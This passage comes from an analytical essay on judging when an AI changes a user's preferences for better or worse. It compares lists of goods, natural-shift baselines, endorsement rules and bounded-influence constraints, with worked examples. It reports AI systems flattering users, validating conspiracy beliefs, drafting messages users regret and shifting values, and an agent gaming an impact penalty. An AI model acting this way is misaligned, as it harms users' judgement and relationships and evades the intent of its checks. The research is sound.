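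Nussbaum thinks this leaves too much open. Some freedoms are trivial or harmful, and some limit others, so a theory of justice has to say which ones matter. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that Sen's procedure can't avoid a view of the good either. The procedure has people question inherited values in open discussion, so it rejects from the start the view that a son shouldn't debate his duties in public.

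Who takes part may also matter more than which procedure they use. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns developed a list of capabilities with a varied group of collaborators, and course notes from Pomona College describe it as quite similar to Nussbaum's. According to another set of notes, Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160*, both philosophers tested their proposals on highly educated, mostly academic audiences and revised them in response. The similarity between the lists could be a sign of real agreement, or it may exist because similar people corrected both.

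### How much an abstract item still settles

Making an item abstract has a cost, which becomes clear when Clara and Bowen try to agree on what affiliation requires.

| Wording of the item | Who accepts it | Verdict on Jun's new preference |
|---|---|---|
| People need good relationships | Clara and Bowen | None |
| Parents and grown children should be able to rely on each other | Clara and Bowen | None, as long as he still helps them |
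| Grown children should be free to live where they like | Clara | Gain |
| Grown children should live with their ageing parents | Bowen | Loss |

The wordings that both accept don't settle the case. Specifying the goods locally doesn't remove the disagreement, because someone in Taichung still has to choose between the last two rows, and that choice determines the verdict.

The abstract wordings still rule some things out. Clara and Bowen would both object if the chatbot had lied to Jun about his parents, if Jun had stopped speaking to everyone he knew, or if Nora had nobody left to call. A list that everyone accepts may therefore work as a minimum standard against serious harm. It will be less useful for judging cases like Jun's, where the new preferences have benefits and drawbacks that reasonable people weigh differently.

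### What people report in 22 countries

Surveys can help show how much people agree about what is good. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) covers 202,898 people from nationally representative samples in 22 countries. Participants answered twelve questions on a 0-to-10 scale, two each about happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Average scores ranged from 5.89 in Japan to 8.10 in Indonesia, although people in different countries may use the scale differently.

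In almost every country, people who had suffered abuse as children, or had felt like outsiders, reported lower flourishing as adults. Other patterns varied a lot between countries. The table shows the gap in average scores where it was widest and narrowest.

| Groups compared | Widest gap | Narrowest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Employed people minus unemployed people | 1.50 (United States) | 0.09 (Kenya) |
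| Married people minus divorced or separated people | 0.92 (Israel) | 0.10 (Argentina) |
| Frequent attenders at religious services minus people who never attend | 2.33 (Hong Kong) | 0.15 (India) |

None of the narrowest gaps is distinguishable from zero. Married people reported higher flourishing than single people in most countries, but lower in India (by 0.39 points) and Tanzania (by 0.35). These correlations don't show that marriage caused the differences, but an AI that treated getting married as evidence of flourishing would be relying on a pattern that reverses in some countries.

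The choice of goods also affects how countries compare. India ranks 12th of the 22 countries without the two questions about money and 19th with them. Its rank therefore depends on whether financial security is part of well-being or only a cause of it, and VanderWeele and colleagues take no position on that.

The study is weaker evidence that people share the list itself. Participants answered questions that researchers had chosen, and a high score for relationships doesn't show whether someone would rank them above freedom or duty. VanderWeele and colleagues limited the index to individual well-being, partly because cultures may agree less about what makes a good community. They also note that the world's religions disagree about spiritual well-being. The index covers common ground partly because it leaves out goods like these, but Clara and Bowen disagree about what a person owes to a family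 or community.

### One list for many societies

Parents and priests can be parochial too, but each of them reaches relatively few people. Laukkonen and colleagues report that Google's AI search summaries have more than two billion monthly users in over 200 nations. If a few base models underlie most of the world's chatbots, a mistake in one list of goods can affect many societies at once.

Ordinary training may add to the problem. Laukkonen and colleagues cite work by Sorensen and colleagues (2024), who found that after alignment training, models gave a narrower range of answers, and the distribution of those answers matched human populations less closely. A user might then hear only Clara's view and never learn of Bowen's. The list may also come from a government. Chinese rules require generative AI to align with the Communist Party's "core socialist values". A user in Shanghai may not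 share those values any more than she shares a Californian company's.

Sen answers that public reasoning can correct a bad list. But people increasingly reason with the help of AI, and Laukkonen and colleagues suggest using it to help groups deliberate. They also observe that language models already push back on requests and mildly chastise users, which can gradually change a culture's norms. The AI may therefore influence the public reasoning that is supposed to set the standard for judging it.

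Suppose that 70% of people in Jun's city think living with one's parents is part of a good life. The city revises its list of goods every year, and the chatbots people use in the discussion pull opinion towards a figure of 20%. If they close a tenth of the remaining gap each year, support after $n$ years is

$$20 + 50 \times 0.9^n$$

per cent. After ten years it is about 37%, so the majority has become a minority. An auditor who compared the chatbots with local opinion would find that the gap had shrunk from 50 points to 17, and might conclude that the company had adapted its product to the city, although only the city had changed.

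The example assumes that the influence lasts and that nothing counteracts it, but neither is certain. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the shift in people's value priorities had almost disappeared by the next task. People in the city might also have changed their minds because they heard good arguments, in which case the new list could be better than the old one. To find out how much the AI influences people, researchers would need to compare discussions with and without it.

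### What the natural-shift baseline avoids, and what it keeps

A natural-shift baseline needs much less agreement about the good. Suppose Jun's wish to live apart, on a scale from 0 to 100, would have risen from 20 to 35 without the chatbot, and rises to 60 with it. By this baseline, the chatbot caused 25 points of the rise. In a city where most of his friends were already moving out, his wish might have reached 60 anyway, in which case the chatbot would have made no difference. The verdict depends on how preferences in each place are already changing, and the designers don't have to choose between Clara and Bowen.

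But local values can be parochial as well. Jun's sister Mei is engaged, and both families expect her to give up her job when she marries. She would have come to accept this if she hadn't talked to a chatbot, but now she wants to keep working. Measured against the baseline, this is a departure, as it was when an AI tutor led Laila to want an education. Using the baseline this way assumes that Mei's wants would have developed in her community's own direction, when much of that direction may come from husbands and in-laws.

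As in Laila's case, a reviewer who investigated the departure could clear the chatbot only by using a list of goods. The baseline imposes outside values on Jun less than a list would, but a list that includes control over one's own work protects Mei better.

### Letting communities choose

Laukkonen and colleagues accept that nobody can write a neutral list. They suggest starting from values that recur in many cultures: bodily and psychological safety, relationships, agency, making sense of one's life and taking part in a moral community. They acknowledge that some traditions rank these below stability, ideological purity or authority, and that whichever values are chosen, many people will find the choice harmful.

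They propose having many centres of decision, which they call polycentric governance. Developers would build adaptable base models, and communities, professional bodies and individual users would add their own norms. A parent might buy a homeschooling package from an education charity, for example. Groups that disagreed with a set of norms could copy and alter it ("fork" it) or switch to another. Clara and Bowen could then each use a chatbot that reflects their own tradition.

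This works less well when people in the same household disagree. If Jun's parents choose the family's assistant, he may get Bowen's values, and if he chooses it himself, he may get Clara's. A right to leave protects Jun and Mei from their families' choices, but it gives priority to individual freedom, which Bowen might reject. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that the shared values must at least not rule out liberty and pluralism. That seems justified to protect people like Mei, though it makes the framework a liberal one.

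Customisation may also fail to remove the base model's tilt. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the earlier research on GPT models, telling later versions the user's country brought their answers closer to local survey results for 71–81% of countries but didn't eliminate the Western default. Even a perfect match with a country's average could be wrong for the person asking. If Jun says he is from Taiwan and the chatbot gives him the average Taiwanese view of family duty, it is still making an assumption about him, though a local rather than a foreign one.

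### Finding out whether people share the list

Researchers could start by asking about specific cases as well as abstract goods, because people who all say that relationships matter may still disagree about Jun. They should also interview people in private, since Mei may not contradict her in-laws in front of them, and include people who do badly under current customs.

An experiment could then separate agreement from deference. Researchers would hold citizens' assemblies in several countries and randomly assign each one to start from a blank page or from the company's list. They would also randomly assign half the assemblies in each group to use AI in their discussions.

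| | No AI in the discussion | AI in the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Blank page | What people propose unaided | Effect of AI on what they propose |
| Company's list | Effect of seeing the list first | Effect of both together |

If assemblies that started with a blank page and no AI produced most of the items on the company's list, those items would have support that neither the list nor the AI had created. If only assemblies that had seen the list supported the items, the participants may have deferred to it. To test for circularity, researchers would give different assemblies different AI models. If the assemblies' lists differed from model to model, that would show that the AI was influencing the standard.

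It also matters who can change the list later. Ratti and Graves interpret Nussbaum's list as open to additions but not removals, so on their reading a society could add a duty to live with one's parents but couldn't delete practical reason. Companies keep control by deciding which proposed changes to accept. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world about its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Laukkonen and colleagues report that OpenAI changed some of the rules in response but rejected certain proposals as too risky, including one on custom political content. The company may have been right about the risk, but the people surveyed could only advise it, not overrule it. There were also few of them, since a thousand people spread evenly over 200 countries would be five per country. It would be stronger evidence that a list belongs to its users if the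 company made a change that they demanded and it didn't want.

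## Rules that combine the two standards or ask for the person's endorsement

Jun may be better placed than Clara or Bowen to say whether wanting his own flat is good for him. A company could ask him instead of consulting a list of goods or forecasting what he would have wanted without the chatbot. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several rules based on this idea. The most permissive requires only that the person approve after the change. Stricter rules also require approval from the person she was before the change, or from everyone she might have become.

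### Approval afterwards, and approval before and after

The permissive rule comes from the debate about nudges, which steer people by arranging their options, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, held that a nudge should leave people better off as judged by themselves. In 2019, Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul examined cases where a nudge changes the values people judge it by, so that they may approve of it only because of that change.

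People often can't judge an experience until they have had it, which is a reason to ask for their approval afterwards. Laila is glad of her AI tutor only once it has made her want an education. But Bob, once influenced, is just as glad of his conspiracy videos, and Nora of her chatbot, so a rule that requires only approval afterwards would allow all three changes.

In 2022, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued that the values people hold before a change should count as well. The strictest way to count them is to require that the person judges the change beneficial both before and after. Bob's videos fail this test because natural Bob objects. Nora's chatbot fails because she used to wish she saw more of her friends. Unfortunately, Laila's tutor also fails, because before she used it she said that education wasn't for girls like her. Under this rule, that adaptive preference is enough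 to reject the tutor.

Pettigrew weighs the values of a person's different selves, which removes the veto but requires deciding how much weight each self gets. Suppose Nora would have scored her change at −10 beforehand and scores it at +20 now. The change passes if her present self gets more than a third of the weight. If the chatbot had made her twice as enthusiastic, more than a fifth would be enough. An AI could therefore get a change approved by making people like it enough afterward.

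### Approval by every self the person could become

Carroll and colleagues, who built the model in which Bob appears, propose a stricter condition that they call unambiguous desirability. It counts preferences that the person never actually comes to have, as long as the AI could have produced them. For each cognitive state $\theta$, let $r_t^\theta$ be the score that someone in that state would give to step $t$. The expected total of these scores under a policy $\pi$ is

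$$V_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_0^\theta + r_1^\theta + \cdots + r_{H-1}^\theta\big].$$

The policy is unambiguously desirable if

$$V_\theta(\pi) \geq V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta,$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing and $\Theta$ contains every state the person could reach under some policy.

Doing nothing always meets this condition, because it ties with itself. Carroll and colleagues therefore add a second condition, Pareto efficiency. It rules out a policy if another unambiguously desirable policy is at least as good by every reachable reward function and better by at least one. They call the combined rule ParetoUD.

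#### A tutor that passes

Ben finds fractions boring but wants to pass his exam. At each lesson, an AI tutor can leave him alone, give him a worksheet or give him a puzzle. The puzzles would make him keen on maths.

| Ben's state when he scores the lesson | Nothing | Worksheet | Puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bored | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Keen | 0 | +2 | +4 |

Over ten lessons, bored Ben scores the puzzles at 20 and the worksheets at 10, while keen Ben scores them at 40 and 20. Both score doing nothing at 0, so both policies are unambiguously desirable. Only the puzzles are Pareto efficient, since both Bens prefer them to the worksheets. The tutor may change what Ben enjoys because neither version of him is worse off.

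Inaction doesn't always satisfy ParetoUD, as Ben's case shows, although *Constructive Alignment* says it does. Inaction always meets the first condition, but it fails the second whenever the AI can do something that some version of the person prefers to inaction and no version likes less.

#### Why only inaction passes for Bob

Natural Bob scores each conspiracy video at −100 and inaction at +10, so showing a video instead of doing nothing lowers his total by 110 points. If the AI shows $k$ videos in $H$ steps, his total is $10H - 110k$, which is below the $10H$ he gives inaction unless $k = 0$. The totals over three steps are as follows.

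| Videos shown | Natural Bob's total | Influenced Bob's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −300 |
| 1 | −80 | −100 |
| 2 | −190 | 100 |
| 3 | −300 | 300 |

Only the first row, inaction, passes. Influenced Bob scores it −300, but he can't veto it because the rule compares every policy with inaction. Natural Bob can therefore veto anything the AI does, and he keeps that veto even if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he opens the app, so the rule avoids lock-in.

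Diana has the same numbers as Bob, so the AI trainer must leave her inactive. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction may be the only policy to pass in many settings, and suggest that developers should then ask whether to build the system at all. That advice is reasonable for a feed that can only show conspiracy theories or nothing, but it is harder to accept for Laila's tutor, which would fail if the Laila who rejects schooling scored its lessons below zero.

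The rule is less restrictive when an AI has more to offer, because each self judges the total and can't veto single steps. Suppose bored Ben scored each puzzle at −1. The tutor could still give him five puzzles if it also gave him five worksheets at +1 each, since his total would be no lower than under inaction. Bob's AI has nothing that natural Bob would accept in exchange for a video.

The rule also gives a veto to selves that only a badly behaved AI would create, so what an AI may do depends partly on the worst it could do. If the tutor were able to humiliate Ben until he scored every lesson at −1, that version of Ben would count as reachable and would rule out the puzzles, even if the tutor never humiliated him. Designers could remove that veto by making the tutor unable to do so.

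### Preferences about how one's preferences change

Under each rule so far, people score outcomes, but they also have views about how their preferences change. Franklin and colleagues distinguish "meta-preferences", which concern what one's preferences are or will be, from "preference-change preferences", which concern how they form. A smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes has a meta-preference. If he would accept losing the craving through arguments and practice, but not through hidden messages in films, he also has a preference-change preference.

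Franklin and colleagues stress that a good result doesn't always justify the method. They point to the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, which prohibited subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour in harmful ways. They draw on an account of autonomy in which learning and deliberately shaping one's own character are acceptable, but manipulation and induced addiction are not.

Preferences like these work well in Viktor's case. He asked the therapy chatbot to help him change, so he endorses both the change and the method, however far it takes him from his baseline. They could also have protected Nora. In her first week, she might have said that she didn't mind growing fond of a chatbot but didn't want it to soothe away her doubts about it. A company could record that wish and make sure its product followed it.

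But a year later she may ask the company to delete it. The chatbot can change her views about how she should change, and if the company always upholds her earlier views, it risks locking her into ones she no longer holds. Franklin and colleagues also warn that a weak meta-preference (a preference about one's own preferences) shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one, so someone still has to judge how much each counts.

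Another approach is to ask what a person would choose under better conditions. The philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes that an AI's statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly those in which they have the relevant information and time to think. Bob would probably reject the conspiracy theories if he saw the evidence. Laila might well want an education if she knew what it could lead to, so her tutor can pass the test even if her earlier self would have objected.

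It is less decisive for Nora. If she were told that friends tend to stop calling people who never reply, she might start replying, or she might think it over for a week and still prefer the chatbot. Her reflection would start from values the chatbot had helped to form. The choice of conditions isn't neutral either. Franklin and colleagues observe that some people feel their true preferences emerge in emotional moments, so a designer who imagines them calm and fully informed is assuming that their calm preferences should count for more.

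### Do people object to influence that harms them?

Approval is a useful test only if people tend to withhold it when an AI has made them worse off. Research on flattering chatbots gives reason to doubt that they do.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models endorse users' actions. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. When given Reddit posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by the forum's community, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

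The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dilemma taken from the forum and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the community. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that was either flattering or not. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table compares those who got flattery with those who didn't.

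| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants trusted the flattering model more, were more willing to use it again and rated its replies as better. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, which covers the first and third experiments, quality ratings were about 9% higher. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made no detectable difference to its effect on their judgement.

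These ratings are only indirect evidence about endorsement rules. Participants rated the replies and the model, but nobody asked whether they approved of having become more sure of themselves. They also gave their ratings immediately, before they could experience consequences such as someone refusing to speak to them. The influence was more clearly bad in the imagined dilemmas, because the community had judged those people to be in the wrong. In the live chats, some participants may have been right.

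The experiments also compared a flattering chatbot with a non-flattering one, which may itself have made people more willing to apologise than they would have been without any AI. The comparison therefore doesn't show how far the flattery moved anyone from a natural-shift baseline.

#### Approval in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The researchers count an interaction as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, or makes her value judgements or actions less true to her own values. Because a transcript seldom reveals what a person values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, looking for cases such as Claude confirming a delusion or a user handing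 over her moral decisions.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, and found two patterns. Some users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, and acted on them by ending relationships or confronting the supposed plotters. Most of these users kept believing the theories. Others sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and often regretted it immediately, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Asking users afterwards whether they approved would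 have identified the harm in the second group but missed most of it in the first.

However, the method partly produces that contrast. The researchers used regret as one sign that an action didn't fit a user's values, so it is unsurprising that the users they identified felt regret. Users who never noticed that a message they sent misrepresented them wouldn't appear in the data. The finding about false beliefs is more informative because the researchers could detect those beliefs from what users did afterward.

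Only some users leave ratings, and a thumbs-up may mean only that a reply was pleasant to read. A Claude model classified the conversations. More than 95% of its classifications fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. Sharma and colleagues add that the approval could reflect a real wish to defer to the AI. If so, some of these users were getting what they wanted, and anyone who calls that harm needs a standard other than their approval.

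Researchers could test whether endorsement is more reliable under better conditions. After a live chat like the one in Cheng and colleagues' third experiment, they could tell participants that the chatbot had been set up to flatter them, show them the other person's account of the quarrel, and ask again a week later whether they stood by their view. If most changed their minds, companies could make endorsement more reliable by giving people information and time. If most didn't, and the other person's account was plainly accurate, endorsement would have failed even under Tarsney's conditions.

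### Limiting how far an AI may move someone

*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, combines several of these ideas. The AI tries to improve a person's well-being as best it can estimate it, but only by policies that meet five constraints. One of them, bounded influence, is a version of the natural-shift baseline. Let $\pi_0$ be a baseline policy and $\theta_t$ the person's preferences at step $t$. The gap between her expected preferences under the AI's policy $\pi$ and under the baseline is

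$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t], \, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),$$

where $d$ measures distance. The policy must satisfy both

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \leq B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \leq \delta_{\max} \text{ at every step.}$$

The first limit is a budget for total influence. Kanwal and Tran describe the second as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula restricts the size of the gap at each step. Suppose a tutor raises Ben's interest in maths by 2 points a lesson above where it would otherwise have been. After three lessons the gap is 6, which breaks a limit of 5 even though the gap never grew by more than 2 points in a lesson. To limit speed, designers would have to restrict how much the gap grows at each step.

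The budget also penalises lasting changes more than brief ones. Over ten lessons, Ben's gaps of 2, 4 and so on up to 20 add up to 110. If he stays that interested for forty more lessons, the gap of 20 in each lesson adds another 800. The AI could avoid most of that 800 by getting him to lose interest again after the exam, much as Krakovna and colleagues' agent put the vase back on the conveyor belt.

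The formula also misses influence whose effects cancel out on average. If a tutor were equally likely to raise Ben's interest by 30 points or lower it by 30, Ben's expected interest wouldn't change, so the formula would register no influence. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence because it compares the full set of probabilities.

Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with context, so it might be minimal intervention in one setting and a human tutor in another. If a good human tutor would have made Ben equally keen, the AI tutor uses none of its budget. This allows for teaching, but only because someone has decided that a tutor's influence is acceptable and that, for example, an advertiser's is not.

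The other four constraints cover matters that a limit on distance leaves out:

- Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values. For example, a man may take on extra work to support his family and end up neglecting them.
- Reflective endorsement limits how dissatisfied the person would be, looking back at the end, with the way things went.
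- Epistemic integrity requires that the AI is not expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences. It doesn't apply to moral disagreements.
- Empowerment under uncertainty asks the AI to keep more of her options open the less sure it is of what she wants.

Reflective endorsement is close to the rule of approval afterwards, so on its own it would allow the change in influenced Bob. Epistemic integrity could block the conspiracy videos whether or not he liked them, and it would also apply to the users whose delusions Claude confirmed. Inner coherence can rule out good changes as well as bad ones. Laila's wants, goals and sense of who she was fitted together when she thought school wasn't for her, and the tutor brought them into conflict. A limit on inner conflict can also protect preferences like that of the fox, who found peace by deciding the grapes were sour.

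Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is suitable for preventing manipulation but insufficient where people's existing preferences "encode structural harm", such as discrimination, addiction and violence. In such cases, they argue, an AI may have to intervene to preserve someone's agency. They add that alignment remains underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements.

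### Using the baseline to detect change and goods to judge it

A two-stage rule would supply that decision from a list of goods, and use the baseline only to find the changes that need one. It could work as follows:

1. Estimate how the person's preferences would have changed without the AI, using comparison worlds chosen in advance.
2. If her actual preferences are close to all of these estimates, stop. Otherwise, go on to the second stage.
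3. Find out what she has gained or lost in goods such as health, knowledge and friendship, and whether she can still revise her new preference.
4. Clear the AI if the change is good for her or does no serious harm. If she has lost something important because of the AI, change the system. If reasonable lists of goods disagree, leave the decision to her.

This puts the warning reading of the baseline into practice. Under the last step, Jun would decide for himself about his flat.

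The table applies the rules to four cases. It uses the version of Nora's case in which she no longer has her earlier options. In Marek's case, the chatbot does not change his course towards heavy gambling. In the baseline column, any large departure from the baseline counts as wrong.

| Case | Baseline alone | Goods alone | Approval before and after | Two-stage rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's conspiracy feed | Reject | Reject, because he loses knowledge | Reject, because natural Bob objects | Reject |
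| Laila's tutor | Reject | Accept, because she gains knowledge and opportunities | Reject, because she didn't want schooling | Accept |
| Nora's chatbot | Reject | Reject, because she has lost her friends | Reject, because she used to want more of their company | Reject |
| Marek's drift without AI influence | Accept | Find harm, though the chatbot didn't cause it | No change by the AI to approve | Accept |

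In these cases, the first stage of the two-stage rule seems to add nothing. The rule avoids the baseline's mistake about Laila, but so does the objective-good standard alone. Using that standard alone also reveals Marek's trouble, which the two-stage rule misses.

Its value lies in reducing false alarms and unnecessary judgements about people's lives. In the earlier example, an app had harmed 100 of its 1,000 users, and a test of goods flagged 80% of them and 15% of everyone else. Now suppose the company applies this test only to users who have moved away from their baselines, and that these include 80% of the harmed users and 30% of the rest. If the two stages err independently, the correct flags fall from 80 to

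$$100 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 64,$$

and the mistaken ones from 135 to

$$900 \times 0.3 \times 0.15 \approx 41.$$

About 61% of the flags are now correct, up from 37%, and the company examines the lives of only 350 users instead of all 1,000. But it misses 36 harmed users instead of 20, because it acts only when a user fails both stages.

The errors may not be independent, though. A chatbot that isolates people slowly could go undetected at both stages, since users' preferences would stay close to the estimates and each loss would be small. Mistaken flags could also fall mainly on one group. If the list of goods treats leaving one's parents as a loss, the second stage will flag most people like Jun, however accurate it is on average. Sending disputed cases back to the user helps only if the people running the test realise their list is open to dispute.

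The first stage can also miss harmful changes. If the company compared its chatbot's effect on Nora only with the previous version's, and that version would have isolated her just as much, the rule would stop before anyone asked about her friends. The same would happen if she lived in a city where nearly everyone had given up human company for chatbots, and the estimate of her unassisted preferences reflected that.

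Marek's case calls for a second check, for signs of serious harm whatever the cause, even when there is no departure from the baseline. If a user says he has borrowed money to keep betting, for example, the chatbot could tell him about a helpline. But the company would have to look for such signs in the conversations of people its product hadn't changed, and users who accept checks on the chatbot's influence may object to broader monitoring of their lives.
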